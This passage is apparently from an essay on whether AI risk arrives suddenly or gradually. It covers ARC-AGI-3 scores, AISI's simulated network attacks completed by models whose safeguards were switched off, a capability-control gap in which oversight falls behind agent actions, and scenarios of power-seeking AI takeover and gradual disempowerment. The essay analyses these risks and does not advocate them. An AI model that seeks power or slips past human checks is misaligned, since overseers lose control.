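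That result supports the gradual view of what happens inside a model, but it offers limited reassurance to anyone monitoring models from outside. Nanda and colleagues could see the skill forming because they had already worked out how the finished network performed arithmetic. Nobody understands most skills in large models that well.

Skills can also appear for reasons other than lower loss. The first ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, asks people or machines to infer a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models that answer without working through the problem still do poorly on it, despite years of scaling. Scores rose only when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 arrived, a change that extrapolating from loss alone would not have predicted.

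### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

Multiplying success rates across steps also gives a prediction about METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50 per cent horizon is the model's half-life:

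success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate is 0.8. It equals the 50 per cent horizon times ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.322. So the 50 per cent horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon for every model. As a check, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512, so a model should succeed about half the time on a task three times as long as its 80 per cent horizon.

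High reliability is much harder to reach. On this model, the 99 per cent horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon. A system that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about four minutes.

Ord thought the formula fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. METR's paper gives a wider gap for models in general, with 50 per cent horizons four to six times as long as 80 per cent ones.

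Claude Opus 4.5 fits the prediction much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original set of tasks, the model's 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. A constant failure rate would have put the 80 per cent horizon at about an hour and a half. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because there were few long tasks to test. METR's range for the 50 per cent horizon extended beyond 20 hours, and METR attributed the upper end to limited data.

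If the mismatch is real, the model may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton reached this conclusion from METR's data, and that Ord then replaced the constant failure rate with a falling one.

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30 per cent of tasks and 10 hours on the remaining 70 per cent, and that its failure rate stays constant during each task. Across all the tasks, the 80 per cent horizon is then 26 minutes and the 50 per cent horizon is 4 hours 51 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. The difficult tasks shorten the 80 per cent horizon, while the easy ones keep the 50 per cent horizon long.

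Zhao proves that this problem is general. For the type of curve that METR fits, any ratio of four or more is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task. More data of the same kind can't show which of these is true. Repeated attempts at the same task can help, but only under further assumptions. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, and if the rate falls, it should be less likely.

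Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five leading models on the original task set, including Opus 4.5, the evidence pointed towards a rising rate. On the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao worked alone, with AI assistants doing much of the mathematics and coding. The analysis relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. An apparent rise could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for AI increases faster than the time people need to complete them.

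Differences between tasks seem to be large. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that in 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. Their statistical model would predict about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. So an AI model tends either to have the skill for a particular task or to lack it, and adding up many such cases can produce a smooth horizon curve.

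This mixing makes overall progress look steadier than progress on any one skill. If a model fails at a constant rate throughout a task, its time horizon must double four or five times before its success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 10 to 90 per cent. On a METR-style curve drawn through Opus 4.5's two horizons, it would have to double almost eleven times. Scores on a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally difficult would lack this smoothing and could rise much faster than the underlying ability.

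### The ARC-AGI-3 record

ARC-AGI-3 may be such a benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, released it in March 2026. It consists of simple games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People who have never seen the games can solve all of them, but the best AI system at release scored 0.50 per cent.

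The scores below come from the semi-private games, which companies can't study in advance. All the models used ARC Prize's standard "harness", the software that connects a model to the game:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | 1 to 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1 June | 1.5% | 1 to 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% | 1 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | 1 to 2.3 |
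| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

ARC Prize reported the June score in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the July record in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September record in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reported the figure for Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The comparison is fair but imperfect. At some point, ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward. It also tested Opus 5 only at "high" reasoning effort, whereas Astra's 62.7 per cent was at "max", up from 54.8 per cent at "high".

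Extending the March and June scores in a straight line gives about 2 per cent for late July, and an exponential curve gives 3 or 4 per cent. Opus 5 scored 30 per cent. By AI Impacts' method, that is roughly five years ahead of the straight line but less than half a year ahead of the exponential curve.

The final column shows steadier progress, with each model in the table multiplying the odds by between three and six. Odds are useful here because they don't flatten out near zero, as percentages do. An ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a simple success rate, so this pattern proves little, but it shows that the same five results can look like a sudden leap or a fairly regular series.

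### A jump in ability or a narrow band of difficulty?

The scoring is one reason for caution. Each game has several levels, and an unfinished level scores zero. For a finished level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent of the credit, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6 per cent. Halving the actions taken on a level can therefore quadruple its score. Later levels also count for more, so in a five-level game the last level is worth five times as much as the first.

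But the squaring probably explains less of the rise than it could have. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need far more actions than people to solve games. Instead, it found a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. If so, the score mostly reflects how many levels a model understands well enough to finish. That leaves the question of why models came to understand so many games within a few months.

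ARC Prize's selection of games would help produce this pattern. Its staff kept a game only if at least two of ten ordinary people could finish it, and they designed games to take no more than about 20 minutes. They also required that random play almost never solve a level. Games that pass these filters may be similar in difficulty, so a steadily improving model could fail nearly all of them one season and solve most of them the next.

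Low scores can also hide progress. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the previous test in the series, advises against treating scores below 5 per cent on that test as meaningful. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 solved 53 per cent of the first ARC-AGI test, and a program from 2020 solved 17 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2 they scored 3.0 and 1.6 per cent. The new test was too difficult for both, so their scores barely showed the large difference in ability.

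The strongest evidence for a narrow band comes from cases where the same model's score changed greatly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent when researchers gave it a specially built harness. The model evidently already had most of the abilities the game required. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness, so the help didn't transfer, and the first result partly reflects the harness builders' ingenuity.

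Memory had a similar effect. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its visible notes and a limited record of past moves. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings that let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official result, but ARC Prize later saw a comparable effect with Astra. A harness that used OpenAI's memory features raised Astra's best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.

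Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. The comparison makes the difference between the models look considerably larger than it is.

The importance of memory suggests that better notes may explain the record. On the standard harness, a model can succeed only if its notes are good enough to continue from. ARC Prize found that Astra reduced each game to a compact, code-like description of its objects and rules, and had seen other models do something similar with less precision. As with the error recovery described earlier, gradual improvement in this one skill could make many games solvable at once when the notes pass a threshold of quality.

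Some evidence still suggests a jump in ability. ARC Prize, which has seen more of these games than anyone, calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, so it did much more than narrowly pass a threshold. Opus 5 had also finished five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

Specialised training is a third possibility. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, which would raise its score without improving it as much at other tasks. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. It made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to reduce the risk, but no one can rule out specialised training from the scores alone.

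On balance, steady growth in ability through a narrow band of difficulty explains more of the evidence, mainly because small changes in memory change the scores so much. To test this, researchers could run older and newer models many times on the same games, with the same harness and reasoning effort, and add games that range from very easy to very difficult. If ability grew steadily, models would have succeeded at the easier games first, and their success rate on each game would have risen over several releases. If ability jumped, one release would have improved on games of widely different difficulty. Testing partly trained versions of a single model would be even better, because it would show whether the skill appeared suddenly during training.

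ARC Prize has some of the necessary records because it saves the reasoning from every AI run. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared that reasoning with a written solution to each public game. The same method could show how many of a game's rules each model had worked out before it failed. If that number was already rising in the spring, while scores were still close to zero, the July jump was detectable in advance.

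## How small capability gains could lead to catastrophe

AI could cause a catastrophe without any of the jumps discussed in the last two sections. A small gain could supply the last missing step of a harmful task. Safeguards could fall behind a capability that grows smoothly. Or many moderate harms could build up until society can no longer repair them.

These arguments don't all lead to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent ones. Extinction means nobody is left alive. Irreversible collapse means people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people, who may be healthy and rich, lose all meaningful influence over their future and every realistic way of regaining it. Any other disaster, however terrible, is recoverable.

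The claim that a disaster would be permanent needs its own evidence, separate from evidence for a recoverable one. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone.

### The last missing step

The argument from threshold effects has four premises:

1. Some harmful tasks have many necessary steps, and completing most of them achieves little.
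2. AI systems can already do nearly all the steps of such a task.
3. An ordinary improvement supplies the rest.
4. Nothing outside the task, such as an alert defender, prevents the harm.

If all four hold, the harm arrives suddenly even though capability did not jump.

The best-documented example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that ends with the attacker in full control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous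 AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

The attempts were more uneven than the averages suggest. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that the first version of Mythos Preview completed, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. One or two difficult steps near the middle would produce this pattern, although ten attempts are too few to be sure. For the network's owner, going from 18 steps to 32 turns a contained intrusion into a total loss of control.

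The gain in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview probably wasn't small. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that models' 80 per cent time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview came out well above that trend. The two versions of Mythos Preview are a better example of a small gain, but luck could explain much of the difference between their results. If two systems each had a 45 per cent chance of success on every attempt, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. However, the later version was also the first to finish AISI's other simulated attack, which suggests a real improvement that testing only newly announced models would have missed.

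A harder test, "Zero Energy", simulates a better-protected company, and AISI did not plant a route into it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The gap between Sol and GPT-6 Astra looks much smaller on tests that mix easy and difficult challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, puts average success on one group of tests at 27 per cent for Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On another group, Sol's success rate on hard challenges was 17 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's was 39 per cent, and neither model solved any of the hardest. A gain that roughly doubled scores on these mixed tests was therefore enough to go from never solving Zero Energy to solving it in every completed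 run.

The fourth premise is the weak one because the simulations leave out security staff who would try to stop an attack. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to what it detected. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats: AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, the goal was narrow, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

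On a well-defended network, then, a successful attack has further steps that these tests did not cover, so the capability threshold is higher but still exists. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards its results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, and Haigh noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, so an attacker with access to a similar model without safeguards could afford to try many targets.

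A company can recover from a hacked network, and even a large cyberattack may do limited damage compared with a global catastrophe. The 2017 WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service cost £92 million, a figure cited in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025). On the threshold argument, harm might arrive suddenly, but its scale depends on the task. For extinction, the missing step would have to be part of a task like making a biological weapon. Bales thinks future language models might help groups build such weapons when they otherwise could not, though he judged in early 2025 that existing models probably added little to the risk. Even if a group did build one, anyone predicting extinction would have to explain why no isolated population would survive.

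### Whether a small lead can be decisive

Thresholds also matter when companies or governments compete. If one of them is slightly ahead and has crossed an important threshold that its rivals have not, it can do something that they can neither do nor prevent. If it uses this ability to gain money, computing power or military strength, its lead grows, and a temporary advantage may become permanent. Bales describes a similar process, in which those with the best access to AI gain power, use it to gain more, and rely on surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it.

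As a result, most people would permanently lose control, though the winners would not. Whether to call that human disempowerment is partly a question of values, since some humans would still be in charge.

Leads in cyber attack have recently lasted for months, at least when the best models are compared with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025 and that the gap has since narrowed. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts it at about four months on short cyber tasks and seven on simulated network attacks. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead means the leader can handle tasks almost three times as long. Such a lead would be decisive only if a very important threshold fell between the two task lengths and the leader could exploit it within seven months.

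Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, doubts that anyone could keep a decisive advantage in AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning from podcast interviews about AI risk, including his. On their reading, he argues that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for that, and that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems much as spam filters block unwanted email.

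LeCun's two points partly conflict. If a breakthrough spreads quickly, no one can monopolise it, but more people can misuse it. His argument is therefore stronger against a permanent takeover by one company than against widespread attacks.

There is good evidence that defenders benefit from the same progress. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how Anthropic responded to the abilities of Mythos Preview with a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Anthropic used its lead in that case to give defenders more time.

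Finding a weakness protects people only if the owners of the affected systems repair it before attackers obtain similar models. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. He also says that the necessary tools and standards already exist, which suggests that the obstacle is slow adoption. AI can find weaknesses faster, but that doesn't help a hospital replace its old computers any sooner.

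The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raises a different problem in the same set of interviews. People can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity, but not from an existential catastrophe. Past success with countermeasures is therefore reassuring only about dangers that leave people alive and free to develop new ones.

### Safeguards that fall behind

Safeguards can also fail because they improve too slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a capability–control gap:

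gap = AI capability − control capacity

Control capacity is everything developers, governments and other institutions can do to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt AI systems. The gap between AI capability and control capacity widens whenever capability grows faster, even if neither changes suddenly.

The subtraction makes sense only if both quantities are in the same units, and nobody has an agreed scale for them. But the idea can be made concrete for a single safeguard. Imagine a company whose AI agents take actions that someone ought to check, such as moving money or changing software. The number of actions doubles every year, while the company adds enough staff and monitoring to check another 200 a day:

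| Year | Actions per day that need checking | Actions per day the company can check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | −300 |
| 1 | 200 | 600 | −400 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | −400 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,000 | −200 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 |

Both kinds of growth are smooth. During the first year, the company's spare capacity increases, and a manager might reasonably conclude that oversight is getting easier. By year four, a quarter of the actions go unchecked because the company lacks the capacity to check them, and by year five more than half do. The company's good record in the early years did not predict this.

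Increasing the number of checks as fast as the number of AI actions might not be enough. Suppose a company leaves 10 AI actions unchecked each day, and both the number of actions and the number it checks double every year. After five years, it would leave 320 unchecked each day. The proportion of unchecked actions would stay the same, but there would be 32 times as many chances for something to go wrong.

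A widening gap does not prove that a safety limit will be crossed. In the same table, the gap widens by 200 between years two and three, yet the company can still check everything. If the growth in AI use then slowed, the limit might never be reached. For example, a gap that went from −300 to −200, −150 and −125, with each change half the size of the last, would widen forever without passing −100. A gap that stays the same can also be unsafe, because a company that leaves 400 actions unchecked every day has inadequate oversight even if that number is not rising.

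A company that has crossed the limit may still avoid disaster, because most unchecked actions are harmless. A single score for control can hide a fatal weakness, since excellent monitoring is little use if nobody can interrupt what it detects. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore prefer separate requirements for each way a system could fail. They also point out that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, some of the actions counted as "checked" in the table would not have been meaningfully checked.

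There is evidence that one part of control, the testing of dangerous abilities, is lagging. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. At AISI's estimated rate, cyber time horizons more than double in five months, so a test can become much easier for the best models while its designers are still building it. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks in AISI's set of short cyber tests on every attempt, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities.

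The other safeguards may still be adequate despite this lag in testing. A developer can restrict who uses a model, limit what it is permitted to do, or postpone the release until testers catch up. The company in the example could let its agents take fewer than 3,200 actions a day. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that frequent changes to AI systems are dangerous only if developers deploy the changes before anyone can assess them.

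This objection is serious because it makes the gap a matter of choice. The usual answer is that competition limits that choice. Bales argues that groups that refuse to hand work to AI will lose out to those that don't. If so, the company may have to choose in year four between accepting unchecked actions and losing its customers to a rival that accepts them. This pressure will be stronger in some industries than in others, and a regulator could remove much of it by applying the same limit to every competitor.

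The gap could leave a society unable to prevent harm, but it doesn't lead to any particular kind of catastrophe. The severity of the harm depends on what the AI systems can do and what people have connected them to.

### Harms that build up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) gave the gradual route its most widely used name, "accumulative" risk. An accumulative risk comes from many less severe harms that gradually weaken society, whereas a "decisive" risk is one in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario as a "perfect storm" of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms slowly converge until they set off a chain of events that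 ends in irreversible collapse, and this last stage can be sudden.

A list of harms is not yet an argument for collapse, since societies live with many problems at once. Bales supplies the missing logic in what he calls a polycrisis model, which makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyber attacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. The harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
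3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality can provoke unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, which gives those with the most power less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

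A simple model shows how powerful this kind of interaction could be. Suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage a year and AI causes three kinds of harm, each worth 4 units a year. Any one alone would leave no lasting damage. Together they cause 12 units, so 2 remain at the end of the first year. Suppose each unrepaired unit lowers the next year's repair capacity by half a unit. The backlog then grows to 5 units in the second year, 9.5 in the third and about 16 in the fourth, even though AI causes the same 12 units of damage every year.

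Bales reaches this result from modest assumptions. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent seeks unlimited resources. Someone who finds a sudden AI takeover far-fetched could accept all of these assumptions.

Bales acknowledges that his third claim is more speculative, and he offers three ways it could come true. Power could become so concentrated that a few governments or companies control everyone else indefinitely. People could hand so many decisions to AI systems that nobody is in control. Or AI systems that seek power could take over, which would be easier in a society already weakened by the other harms. The first two are forms of permanent disempowerment. Extinction would result mainly from the third, and Bales says that the polycrisis strengthens existing arguments that AI could take over but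 doesn't provide an independent one. He adds briefly that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, and that new weapons could cause a catastrophe directly.

The argument's main weakness is that it leaves out how people might respond to early damage. In the repair model, if alarm at the first year's damage led people to raise their repair capacity from 10 units to 15, they would clear the backlog in the second year, and the crisis would end. Bales concedes in a footnote that dramatic accidents could encourage careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. He leaves such effects aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to identify a danger, but it means his model can't show how likely the danger is.

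### Losing control without a crisis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which people gradually lose influence over society because AI systems replace them in the roles that gave them that influence. Jedlička's account of the paper describes this in three areas. In the economy, AI takes over labour and decisions, so businesses no longer need people. In culture, AI produces much of the material that shapes what people believe and want. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI governs without democratic participation.

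A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has a practical reason to keep them reasonably content, because they can refuse to cooperate. If the state can tax AI companies and use AI systems as its police and civil servants, it loses that reason. Citizens may still be able to vote, but they have less to bargain with if officials begin to ignore the results. This can happen without anyone planning it, and each time AI replaces people, the change may save money or improve a service.

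Even competent AI systems could produce bad results. Bales suggests they may work best when they pursue something easy to measure, such as national income, which is only a rough guide to what people care about. A highly polluting industrial policy might raise income without making anyone's life better. People already make this mistake, but AI systems could make it on a larger scale, with fewer people in a position to object.

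This route leads to a permanent loss of human control with no disaster along the way. Permanence is hard to establish, because people often delegate decisions and take them back when they are unhappy with the results. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that even heavy dependence on AI does not amount to permanent loss of control unless people have also lost every realistic way of restoring their influence. Bales gives several reasons why they might: elites may benefit from the arrangement, people may lose the skills to run things themselves, and any group that withdraws on its own may fall behind its rivals. These reasons show that recovery could be hard, but not that it would be permanently impossible.

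The possibility still matters to any estimate of the total risk. In simplified form, Sienicki and Sienicki's calculation is:

existential risk = (chance of an AI catastrophe × chance that its effects are permanent) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

Here "catastrophe" means a civilisation-scale disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of one is 10 per cent and that one in twenty such disasters would have permanent effects. The chance of a disaster with permanent effects is then 0.5 per cent. If gradual disempowerment had a 2 per cent chance of happening without a disaster, it would add four times as much to the total risk of permanent harm. Someone who looks only for disasters could therefore overlook most of that risk.

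### Would people resist?

Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes harms worse but leaves out people's reactions, which could slow the harms down. In their scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have more recently gone on strike for protection against AI. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be more effective than earlier movements because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. In the terms of the gradual argument, organised resistance would be a limiting factor.

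Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, economies and traditions, and AI is already spreading through them at different speeds. This is probably his best point against a permanent loss of control, because a region that kept people in charge could help others recover. Supporters of the gradual scenarios can reply that such a region would face the competitive pressure that Bales describes, since it would have to stay rich and secure enough to survive alongside rivals that had handed more of their economies and armies to AI.

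Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, as Jedlička acknowledges, but they assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI would contain it. That would break the historical pattern, since past rulers needed soldiers and police who could change sides. The historical examples also show only that people resist new technology, not that resistance stops it. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

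Jedlička proposes that the most abrupt change may be social. If enough people come to believe that AI is about to transform the world, they may act on that belief before it comes true, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. He calls the resulting sudden break in politics and society a "social singularity". It could lead to strict controls, in which case the warnings about AI would have helped prevent what they predicted. It could also lead to violent conflict, or to a failed revolt that leaves the existing powers stronger.

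Unrest is another way for smooth technical progress to have sudden consequences. It would not show up in measures of AI capability, and it might happen well before AI reached any dangerous threshold. Jedlička doesn't say when resistance would succeed, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His critique makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment seem less likely, but it doesn't establish how much less likely.

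The repair model leaves open whether alarm increases society's capacity faster than the harms reduce it. The response to AI's cyber abilities in 2026 is a small test of this. Alarm led to countermeasures, including Anthropic's programme for defenders, harder tests at AISI and more urgent advice from the NCSC. But in December AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration in these abilities would slow down.

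## When AI improvements speed up further improvement

The second premise of the gradual argument is that AI keeps improving and that some improvements may speed up others. Exponential growth doesn't require the percentage growth rate to rise. Bacteria that double every hour grow at a constant percentage rate, yet, as *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* points out, they stay invisible for a day or two and then cover the dish within hours.

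If AI systems do AI research, the growth rate could rise. The first doubling might take a year, the second ten months, and the third eight and a half months. Extending the earlier trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart would then underestimate progress, even if no single system jumped ahead.

### The nuclear comparison

The essay on bacteria, from the website for a book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, repeats his comparison of self-improving AI with a nuclear reactor. It stresses that an ordinary change is enough to make neutrons multiply instead of dying out. Adding a little uranium raises the multiplication factor smoothly past one, and no individual neutron behaves differently.

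The comparison with a nuclear reactor is less helpful on either side of the threshold. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations, which is steady exponential growth. A reactor would resemble accelerating AI research only if that factor kept rising as neutrons accumulated. Below the threshold, the neutrons die out, but a company keeps the algorithms it has already developed, so progress from a weak feedback loop in AI would slow down without stopping.

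AI improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This slows progress even if, as the Astral Codex Ten essay objected, AI research has no equivalent of lost neutrons. Whether progress speeds up overall depends on how this effect compares with the extra research that better AI can do.

### A model of the loop

Economists already had a model of how technology responds to research effort, and several groups have applied it to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a simple version ("R&D" is research and development). A is the level of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve. E is the research input, or the effective number of researchers. In each unit of time, A increases by E^λ × A^(1−β). Dividing by A gives its growth rate:

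growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.75, they make only 68 per cent more, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software has become four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the previous rate.

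While people do the research, hiring limits E. Once AI systems do all of it, a company whose software doubles in efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β is the returns parameter.

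Suppose a company doubles its research staff. Progress speeds up at first, then slows as ideas get harder to find. The number r is how many times the software has doubled by the time progress returns to its original pace. Under full automation, every doubling of the software also doubles the research input, which is enough for r more doublings.

Take two cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ is 0.75, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.35, r is 0.7 and each takes 1.11 times as long. The table compares them with steady growth:

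| Doubling | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.1 | 12 | 13.3 |
| Third | 8.5 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Tenth | 2.5 | 12 | 30.6 |
| Total for all ten | 62 | 120 | 200 |

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but in this model it follows only if r is above 1. Even in the last column, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in less than 17 years, which may be enough for the gradual argument.

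The table also leaves out how much automating research would speed up progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher one day. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

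Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden (2025), therefore treats the initial speed-up separately from r. Suppose automation multiplied research input by only ten in the r = 0.7 case. Progress would become 2.2 times as fast and then gradually slow, but software would improve about 200-fold before the pace fell back to its old level. Showing that r is below 1 would rule out lasting acceleration, but not a large burst of progress.

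### Why the infinite endpoint is not a prediction

In the r = 1.5 case, the doubling times keep shrinking, and their total never exceeds about 75 months. The equation therefore gives an infinite software level after a little more than six years. Nobody expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and that hardware speed is limited. Economists have also tested such models mainly on growth of a few per cent a year.

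Software must eventually approach physical limits, and r must then fall below 1. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the remaining room for improvement at roughly a trillionfold, or about 40 doublings, with wide uncertainty. If r stayed at 1.5 all the way, software would reach this limit about two days before the date when progress would otherwise become infinite, so almost all of the acceleration would still happen. More likely, r would decline well before that limit, but nobody knows how early.

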